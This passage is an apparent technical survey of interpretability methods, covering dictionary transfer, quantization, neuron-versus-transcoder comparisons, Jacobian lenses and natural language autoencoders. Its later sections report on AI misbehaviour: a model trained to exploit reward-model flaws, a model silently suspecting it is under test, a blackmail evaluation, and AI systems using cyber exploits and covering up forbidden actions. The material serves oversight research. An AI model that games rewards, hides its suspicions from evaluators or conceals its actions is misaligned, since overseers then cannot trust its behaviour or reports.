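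The base dictionaries did less well on unexplained variance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses concepts it already has, and also adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token. Missing those new concepts would raise unexplained variance but hardly affect the added loss. If this is right, low added loss is not very reassuring for safety research, where the new concepts may be the interesting ones and could include whatever makes a chat model refuse a dangerous request. The comparison also somewhat favored the base dictionaries, because the chat dictionaries were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format, not on real conversations.

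*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar test on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Base and chat dictionaries worked almost equally well in the chat model at five layers, but not at the deepest layer. Ghilardi and colleagues also had to treat the last layer separately, so that layer seems a sensible place to check before reusing a dictionary.

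Transfer failed much more badly for the first Gemma 2B. Fine-tuning changed its weights unusually much, and dictionaries trained on the base model could not reconstruct the chat model's activations. Researchers can check for this problem in advance by comparing both versions' activations on the same text. The average cosine similarity was only 0.67 between the Gemma base model and a version fine-tuned for Python code. It was 0.96 between Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned for mathematics, where the base dictionary still worked reasonably well.

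Dictionaries trained on a base model can fail on the fine-tuned version's massive activations, even where they mostly transfer well. These activations occur on less than 1% of tokens, such as the first token and some line breaks, but the errors spread to later tokens. A little extra training can fix this. For Mistral 7B, 5 million tokens were enough to make a base model's dictionary about as good as one trained on the chat model with 800 million.

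Google DeepMind used this approach for Gemma Scope 2. It started each chat dictionary from the finished base dictionary and continued training on responses that the Gemma 3 chat models wrote to prompts from public datasets. This made training faster and L0 more stable. It also lets researchers directly compare what a particular latent does in the base and chat models. A label from the base model is a good first guess for the chat model, but it needs checking because further training can change what a latent responds to.

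*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* fine-tunes the Gemma 3 1B chat model separately on four tasks and keeps the dictionary fixed to measure which latents change. The paper argues that any change must then come from the model. That is true, but a fixed dictionary can only describe changes using the directions it already has. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, part of it may appear as activity in unrelated latents, and the rest ends up in the reconstruction error.

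Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning one shared set of latents for the base model and the fine-tuned one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies this method. Earlier crosscoder work had reported concepts with no direction in the base model. But as the paper's title indicates, the way a crosscoder enforces sparsity can produce artefacts, so such a concept may not be new.

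### From a small model to a larger one

A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B can't read the activations of Gemma 2 9B, because it expects 2,304 numbers and gets 3,584. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, solve this with two learned linear maps:

x_large ≈ P_up x_small + b_up

x_small ≈ P_down x_large + b_down

To train the maps, they run both models on the same text and minimise the squared errors. An extra term encourages each map to undo the other. To use the small model's dictionary on the large model, one can map an activation down, encode and decode it as usual, and map the result back up. Multiplying the matrices together gives a new dictionary that does all of this in one go:

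W_enc′ = W_enc P_down

W_dec′ = P_up W_dec

The offsets change in a similar way.

The transferred dictionary isn't good enough to use as it is. When Chen and colleagues moved a dictionary from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model, unexplained variance rose from 21% to 42%. One reason is that the transferred directions span at most 2,304 dimensions, so the dictionary misses whatever the larger model represents in its other 1,280.

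A map also can't supply anything that the small model never computed. Chen and colleagues ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model, and ran its later layers. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and well above GPT-2 medium (2.77). Combining Gemma 2 2B and 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

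The transferred dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. Training a dictionary for Pythia 160M to explain about 90% of the variance took 30% to 50% fewer FLOPs when it started from a Pythia 70M dictionary than when it started from random numbers. This figure includes the compute for training the maps, but it assumes that the activations are already on disk and that the smaller model already has a dictionary. For narrow dictionaries, training the maps took more compute than it saved.

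Probes transferred better. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M was about as accurate on mapped activations from Pythia 160M as a probe trained on the larger model. Transferring a single probe saves hardly any computing, because fitting the maps almost certainly takes far more activations from the larger model than training a new probe on a few hundred labelled sentences. It could be worthwhile for someone with many probes to transfer.

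Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, directions that researchers add to activations to change what a model writes. These vectors were meant to make Gemma answer in a language other than English. The transferred vectors worked on average. For some languages they worked about as well as vectors made for the target model, but for others they did almost nothing. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages.

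Individual latents showed a similar pattern. To separate latents for sentence structure from latents for meaning, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as changing "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" to "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a latent structural if it was active on every version and semantic otherwise. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. If so, a latent for the last comma in a list would probably transfer well, but one for Texas might not.

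A latent's effects can also change. One latent in GPT-2 small turns off an attention head in a later layer. After Chen and colleagues moved it to GPT-2 medium, it could still do this, but it also had the opposite effect, which they find somewhat mysterious. Someone who reused the latent's original description without testing it would have missed this second effect.

All of these pairs come from the same family of models and share a tokenizer, so the results give little evidence about moving a dictionary from Gemma to Llama. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) avoids maps by training one dictionary on several different models together, but it tests this on models for images and captions, not large language models.

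### A smaller model as a stand-in

A researcher can also study only the small model and assume that the explanation holds for the large one. This sometimes works, as in the study of tool calls, where models of different sizes shared much the same mechanism. But two models can also produce the same answer through different mechanisms.

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested stand-ins on questions about long documents, such as which state's law governs a 6,000-word contract. It builds on LIME, which deletes random words from a text, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a formula that scores each word. LIME doesn't need activations, so it also works on closed models. But it takes a lot of computing on long documents, because there are thousands of words to score and every altered copy requires another run of the model.

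Their method uses a small model to narrow the search. The small model scores the paragraphs first, then the sentences in the best paragraphs. After that, the large model scores individual words, but only in the passages that are left. To check an explanation, Liu and colleagues deleted the words it ranked highest and measured how far the large model's confidence in its answer fell. The results for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on legal contracts were:

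| How the words got their scores | Effect of deleting the top words |
|---|---|
| LIME on GPT-4o, whole document | 0 |
| LIME on a small Qwen model, whole document | 0 |
| Qwen narrows the search, GPT-4o scores the words | 0.481 |
| GPT-4o does both | 0.489 |

The small model found the relevant passages about as well as GPT-4o did, and the results for DeepSeek V3 and for scientific papers were similar. LIME scored 0 even on GPT-4o itself, so at this length the method probably fails whichever model it uses, and the second row doesn't prove that Qwen uses different words from GPT-4o. The experiment supports using a small model to find relevant passages, but it doesn't show how often the two models rely on the same words.

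A made-up case shows what can go wrong if they don't. Suppose both models correctly answer that Illinois law governs a contract. The large model relies on the clause about governing law, and the small one relies mostly on the company's address, which also happens to be in Illinois. Deleting each passage changes the score of "Illinois" as follows:

| Deleted passage | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
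| Clause on governing law | −4 | −0.5 |
| Company address | −0.5 | −4 |

With the small model's effects as predictions for the large one, agreement under intervention is

1 − (3.5² + 3.5²) / (4² + 0.5²) ≈ −0.5

Predicting that neither deletion has any effect would be more accurate. The explanation could also mislead someone into expecting the large model to fail on a contract where the address and the governing law differ, when it would get the answer right.

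Using the small model to narrow the search would give some protection here. If it passed on only the address, removing the address would barely change the large model's output, and the researcher could tell from the low scores that something was wrong. But the explanation would still lack the clause that matters. The problem can still occur with a distilled model, which is a small model trained to imitate a larger one's predictions, because that training rewards the right output regardless of how the model produces it.

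### Quantized versions of the same model

Quantizing a model means storing its weights in fewer bits. This doesn't change its layers or the length of its activations, so existing dictionaries still fit. It also saves a lot of memory, so Gemma 4 31B can run on a single 24-gigabyte GPU. Going from 32 to 16 bits appears to be harmless, since Lieberum and colleagues found a negligible difference in added loss when they used 16 bits for both Gemma 2 and its dictionaries.

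Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested lower precision, rounding the weights of Gemma 2 2B to between 8 and 4 bits. Duan ran the original and rounded models on the same 500,000 tokens, encoded both sets of activations with the same Gemma Scope dictionary, and calculated the correlation between each latent's activity in the original model and in the rounded one. Duan classed a latent as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, damaged if it was below 0.5, and degraded if it was in between. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

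| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model seemed to predict text better than the original, although nearly a fifth of the latents had degraded. This result may be unreliable, because the original model's perplexity in the test was 459, whereas the loss that Chen and colleagues measured for Gemma 2 2B on web text corresponds to a perplexity of about 12. The texts were different, but a gap that large suggests the model was not working normally. A second way of calculating perplexity gave 46, which is still high. Pythia 70M showed no improvement at any precision, but it supports the milder claim that latents can degrade while prediction barely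 worsens. At 7 bits, its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of its latents degraded.

The percentages also depend on the correlation cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of latents survived with a cut-off of 0.8 and 44% with a cut-off of 0.95. Duan counted only latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand, which left 7,144 of the 16,384 in the Gemma dictionary. A latent for Texas might well be active too rarely to count. The experiment also used the simplest kind of rounding, while widely used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ try to limit the errors. And because the dictionary stayed fixed, a low correlation might only mean that a concept's direction had moved. Training the dictionary some more on the quantized model's activations might then recover the latent, as it does for chat models, but Duan didn't try this.

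Latents with higher peak activity in the original model were more likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of latents in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, damaged mostly the same latents. A researcher applying old findings to a compressed model can therefore start by rechecking the latents that were never strongly active.

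But checking latents one by one may not be enough. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. The paper suggests that each latent remains usable but that combining many slightly degraded ones becomes unreliable. If a definition needs five concepts, and each independently remains usable 90% of the time, all five are usable only 59% of the time. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation in these models' activations. If it is correct, a quantized stand-in could have working latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin and still fail to connect them as the original model does.

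## Compression without a dictionary: projections, neurons, lenses and written descriptions

Even if a dictionary is reused, somebody had to train it and label its latents. Several methods shorten an activation without a dictionary. The one that needs the least compute is projection, which multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a shorter list of numbers.

### Fewer numbers, same distances

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a collection of activations varies most. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, the second has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. With the first k components as the columns of a matrix V, the compressed activation and its reconstruction are

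z = Vᵀ(x − x̄)

x̂ = x̄ + Vz

where x̄ is the average activation. No other linear method with k numbers leaves less variance unexplained. Going from 2,304 numbers to 1,024 in Gemma 2 2B takes 4.7 million FLOPs per token, about a thousandth of the forward pass.

A random projection doesn't even look at the data. It fills a matrix R of k rows with random numbers from a normal distribution and calculates z = Rx/√k. Perhaps surprisingly, this roughly preserves the distances between activations. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that the number of dimensions this requires depends on how many points there are and not on how long they are. In one standard version, some projection to k dimensions keeps all squared distances among N points within a factor of 1 ± ε if

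k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

and trying random matrices will turn one up. For 10,000 activations and ε = 0.3, this gives

4 × 9.21 / 0.036 ≈ 1,024

At that setting, the distances are off by at most 16%. With ε = 0.1, the bound requires 7,895 dimensions, which is no help for Gemma 2 2B because its activations have less than a third as many. The bound is more useful for longer activations, such as those of Llama 3.1 405B, which have 16,384 numbers and would still need only 1,024 at the looser setting. The bound also covers the worst of 50 million pairs. With 1,024 dimensions, the squared distance between a typical pair is off by only about 4%.

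A random projection can make a probe less accurate even if it approximately preserves distances. Suppose a property shifts activations along one direction, while everything else about the text varies them equally in all 2,304 dimensions. After rescaling, a random projection to 1,024 dimensions keeps the length of the shift, but the variation from all 2,304 dimensions is now concentrated in 1,024, so there is more noise in each. The ratio of shift to noise falls to √(1,024/2,304), or two thirds, of its original value. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on full activations would fall to about 0.91. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

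PCA has a different problem because it can merge similar concepts. The Texas and Oklahoma directions from earlier have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the two concepts are equally common and never occur together, the first principal component is the sum of the two directions and the second is their difference. The first holds 75% of the variance, so keeping only that component gives a good reconstruction score. But its value only means "Texas or Oklahoma", and dropping the second component loses the information the model needs to choose between Austin and Oklahoma City. Principal components must also be perpendicular, so there can be at most 2,304 of them, fewer than the number of concepts if superposition is right.

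Neither method accounts for how the model uses an activation. Two changes of equal length can have very different effects on the output, and distance doesn't measure that difference. Projections are useful for storage, for finding similar activations and for a first look at a dataset, but supporting a causal claim requires a method closer to the model's own computation.

### The model's own neurons

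Each MLP block already contains many neurons, which researchers can study without training anything new. They mostly gave up on neurons because so many respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski revisited them in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asking what transcoders provide that neurons don't.

The models they studied use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input x:

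a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

The function σ sets most negative values close to zero, but the second factor can have either sign, so a neuron can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. A strongly positive neuron responds mainly to the direction w_up + w_gate, and a strongly negative one to w_up − w_gate. For each token, they keep only the largest values, usually about 50 or 64 of them, and set the rest to zero.

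This turns the block into a kind of transcoder. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so it gets 20,480 units. Recording 64 of them takes about 2,000 bits, compared with 41,000 for the block's full output at 16 bits per number.

At first the pruned neurons did badly, with a larger reconstruction error than the average output would have had. One small addition changed this, a trained matrix of 2,560 by 2,560 numbers that corrects the pruned output. It has 6.6 million parameters, while a transcoder with 262,144 latents has 1.3 billion. To compare predictions, they used the KL divergence,

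KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the altered model's. With the matrix in place, KL was lower for neurons than for transcoders, and this held across several models. Unexplained variance was still much higher. Extra correction terms reduced it but did nothing for KL, so some of what a transcoder reconstructs doesn't seem to matter for the model's predictions. One reservation is that the correction matrix trained partly on KL itself, which gives neurons an advantage over any transcoder that trained only to reconstruct.

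Neurons also did at least as well as transcoders on the 113 probing tasks in all eight comparisons. The exceptions were individual tasks about bigrams (two-token phrases), so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more phrases. The best neuron for each phrase had an average AUROC of 0.988. But in the text that activated the chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder's latent was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time and the neuron almost never. A neuron's activation can rank texts with "prime minister" above most others even if the neuron responds mainly to something else.

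Readability depends on which activations are sampled. In one test, a language model has to tell texts that activate one unit from texts that activate others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents when the texts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. This fits the older finding that neurons are polysemantic, though their strongest activations often have a single meaning.

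### Neurons in disguise

When Shabalin and Piotrowski drew attribution graphs for the same prompts with transcoders and with neurons, many of the nodes looked alike. They then checked the weights, counting a latent as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In 2,560 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions rarely exceeds 0.06. In most of the 13 released transcoders they examined, the neuron features formed a separate cluster.

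Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of the activity. In late layers of Gemma 3, they made up 5.9% of latents and 57.9% of activity in the 1B model, and 37.1% of latents and 82.8% of activity in the 27B model. Their share of latents rose because the larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. Early layers of Gemma 3 4B had almost no neuron features.

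A neuron feature is typically active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts, so it isn't an exact copy. The neuron's value still predicts very well whether the feature is active, with a median AUROC of at least 0.977.

To find out which latents reflect something real in the model, they trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in random seed. The table counts the latents that had a close match in the other run.

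| Width | Latents that recur | Of these, neuron features | Recurring latents that are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65k | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256k | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Making the transcoder 32 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring latents. At a million latents, about 98% had no close match. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that widening transcoders is a poor way to find more stable latents. There is still some reason not to give up on widening yet, because the number of recurring latents that don't correspond to a neuron increased fivefold (last column), and at the largest width they made up most of the recurring latents.

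Another test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the real MLP block. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, so it describes what a block does near a given activation. The two Jacobians had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same figure, and all the other latents together reached 0.05. In TopK transcoders, many of these other latents had also stayed fairly close to their random starting points, with a median similarity of 0.48, but in transcoders with learned thresholds, most latents in use had moved a long way.

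The pattern also appears in previously known mechanisms. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Transcoders for that layer contain neuron features for these neurons, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoders can still pick out narrow concepts, such as bigrams, and combine neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to other things. Transcoder latents combine two to four neurons into a clean representation of "red". Gemma Scope's transcoders also did better in attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active latents per token, where more of the path from prompt to answer ran through readable units instead of error terms. Transcoders may also be worth the extra compute in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model uses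 the extra concepts as units, and they checked faithfulness only for small changes to activations, not full interventions.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, makes a much stronger claim for neurons. It argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. In one image model, ordinary improvements to the architecture raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. The results for Gemma support a more modest version of it, because they concern strong activations, mostly in later layers.

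A researcher looking for the circuit behind an answer could reasonably start with neurons, since they require no computation beyond running the model. But only MLP blocks have neurons, so the researcher would need another method for the residual stream, where a probe might detect a representation of Texas after layer 12.

### Reading the residual stream as words

The logit lens takes W_U, the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into scores for the vocabulary, and applies it early, to the activation h of some middle layer:

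logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If "Texas" is near the top halfway through the Dallas sentence, that suggests the model has an intermediate step there. The method needs no training, but it assumes that directions mean the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. This is roughly true near the end of the model and much less so earlier.

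At Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with one matrix per layer. They calculate how a small change to an activation at one token changes the final layer at the same token and all later ones, and average over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

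Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

When J is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens. Averaging the Jacobian over texts helps separate the model's general tendency to output a word from effects specific to one text. The lens shows which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

The lists can contain intermediate steps that the model never writes out. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". On a two-step question, it gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but only meaningless fragments in the layers before them. The tuned lens, a third method whose matrices are trained to match the model's final predictions, tended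 to give the answer without the intermediate steps.

### A small share of the variance

Each row of W_U J is the direction of one vocabulary token in a given layer. Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation by a sum of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The sum never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, so it is a very poor reconstruction, but it captures much of what the model can report.

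They tested this by asking Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped its chosen concept for another from the same category. They took a direction for each concept from activations on prompts like "Tell me about soccer" and split it into the part that lens directions could describe and the remainder. All the changes were the same size.

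| What they swapped | New concept among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The concepts' lens directions | 88% |
| The describable part, 6–7% of the variance | 59% |
| The remainder, about 93% of the variance | 5% |

When the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its 5% fell to zero. This is strong evidence against judging a compressed activation by how much variance it keeps. A method that sorts directions by variance, as PCA does, won't necessarily keep the 6–7% of variance that determines the model's output.

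The model still uses the remainder for purposes other than reporting. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages that called for a past-tense verb. When they asked it only to continue a passage, it used the right tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared at the same words of the passage. So the model can have information even when the matching word is missing from the lens. The lens also shows only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they relate. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

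### What a lens costs

Fitting J takes one backward pass for each number in the final activation, and each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method, timed the fit on GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. Fitting on 100 short texts took 40 minutes on one L4, a modest data-centre GPU. More texts brought little improvement, although early layers were slower to settle.

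These backward passes don't need gradients for the weights, so each takes about as much computing as a forward pass. For Gemma 2 9B, 100 texts of 128 tokens would take

2 × 9 billion × 128 × 3,584 × 100 ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

or a little over two hours on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion FLOPs per second. That covers all 42 layers. Training a single dictionary of 131,072 latents on 8 billion tokens takes more than 50 times as much, and its latents would still need labels. Anthropic's recipe of 1,000 texts would take ten times longer, about a day.

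Reading the full list of words at one layer of GPT-2 medium adds 17% to the computing for each token, because the vocabulary is so large. To watch only for particular words, one can multiply J and W_U beforehand and keep the rows for those words. Watching for 1,000 words at five layers this way adds less than 2%.

Replacing the matrix J with a much narrower one would lose a lot of its variation. In GPT-2 medium, capturing 90% of that variation took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 possible directions, depending on the layer.

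### Replications and the J++ lens

Anyone with the weights of an open model can fit a lens, and several people outside Anthropic quickly did. *JLence* reimplements the method and its experiments for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters, on an Apple M3 Max with 64 gigabytes of memory.

Elie, in *J-space, open models*, found that two separate fits for the same model gave nearly identical geometry, with a similarity of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. Different models scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Elie also found the distinct early, middle and late groups of layers that Anthropic had described. The lens needs careful reading because at most a quarter of a change's immediate effect on the output carried over to the next token, and only 3% to 6% did in the deepest layers. An AI agent designed and ran most of these experiments, and Elie doesn't claim expertise in the field,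 so the results are weaker evidence than a specialist's replication.

Results on GPT-2 were worse. *J-Lens*, which describes a failed replication, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, and that going from 30 to 150 texts barely helped. The engineer's analysis of GPT-2 medium also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the next token. There the cause seemed to be that a few directions in J were about ten times too strong and favoured grammar and punctuation over meaning. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix,

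J + λI

weakens their influence, and at layer 12 the score rose to 0.294, above the logit lens's 0.275. Predicting the next token isn't the main purpose of the Jacobian lens, so a low score there is not fatal. Still, the failures suggest that the method may need adjusting for small or old models, and the logit lens is a sensible baseline because it costs nothing to fit.

Two later versions try to clean up the average. *R-lens* changes the rules of the backward pass so that fewer errors build up on the way back to early layers, which makes the word lists there clearer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, build on this with the J++ lens. They noticed that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which the original lens weights as heavily as all the others. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian J_c to each, and combines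 them with learned weights:

J++ = Σ w_c J_c

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor lists, and a final filter removes spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading it takes no more computing than before. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, but they present the work as preliminary.

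### Turning an activation into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English. These can express ideas that a list of single words can't, such as "the user seems to be a native Russian speaker".

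It has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces an activation.

1. The researchers collect activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale them all to the same length.
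2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the texts they came from and writes short summaries of what a model would be attending to. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this step, the verbalizer writes nonsense. After it, the pair explains 30% to 40% of the variance.
3. Reinforcement learning then takes over, with no more summaries to imitate. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions z, and each earns the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely.
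4. At the same time, the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error on those descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps to keep the text readable.

After training, the autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance. The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even to make sense, so training could in principle have produced a private code between the two parts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

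A written description can be about 500 tokens long. At 18 bits per token, that is 9,000 bits, compared with 86,000 for an activation of Gemma 3 27B. A list of active latents can be even shorter, but readers need a label for every latent to understand it, while they can read a description directly.

For Gemma 3 27B, the autoencoder's reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, for a single layer. At $5 per GPU-hour, that cost about $2,900, on top of the earlier training. Writing a 500-token description then takes 500 forward passes through a model as large as the original. This requires about 27 trillion FLOPs, roughly 9,000 times as many as reading the full vocabulary with a Jacobian lens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

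### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. More training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

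It is easy to check a statement against the text, but harder to check the statements researchers want, which are about what the model is "thinking". In the Dallas case, the verbalizer might mention Texas because the activation contains Texas. But the verbalizer is itself a language model that has learned where Dallas is, so it could add Texas on its own. The reconstructor has learned this too, and could turn "Dallas" into an activation that includes Texas whether or not the description mentions it, so good reconstruction doesn't show whether the verbalizer found Texas in the activation or added it.

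An intervention gives better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the line mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice and the carrots to cheese, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model usually stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description had therefore captured something the model used, but not precisely enough for the reconstruction to replace the original activation.

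### Audits and monitoring

Descriptions can also suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

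Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved this way. Agents with the autoencoder could find the root cause without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text gave no reliable improvement. They had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

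The autoencoder's advantage had limits. Agents that could search the right part of the training data did well without it, and it did not help them find many more of the odd behaviours. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer never mentioned reward models. Because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. That is a legitimate advantage for a company auditing its own model, but it makes the comparison with SAEs less even.

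The researchers also used the descriptions to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted a transcript if any description mentioned a test. This happened in two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers. On a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, though, the model stated its suspicion more often than the descriptions showed it, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

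Lindsey (December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of fully explaining neural networks and now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

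Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team has also put more work into investigating misbehaviour, after Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

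## Whether compressed representations preserve what full activations show

A researcher who draws conclusions from latents, or from any other compressed representation, relies on an argument with three premises:

1. The compressed representation keeps whatever the researcher needs.
2. If it lost something important, the average scores would show it.
3. Whatever it leaves out has no structure of its own, so researchers can treat it as noise.

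If all three premises were true, latents would lead to the same conclusions as full activations with less computing. Most of the experiments that test the premises use SAEs, and each premise fails in some of these experiments.

### Probes on latents and on full activations

Probing is a useful first test because the right answers are known. If a dictionary splits activations into meaningful concepts, a probe trained on a few latents should need fewer examples, and be less likely to fit accidental patterns, than one trained on all 3,584 values of a Gemma 2 9B activation.

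Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, saved the residual stream at the last token after layer 20, and encoded it with a Gemma Scope dictionary. For each latent they calculated

gap = |average value on "yes" texts − average value on "no" texts|

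and trained a simple classifier on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gaps. They also trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the raw activations.

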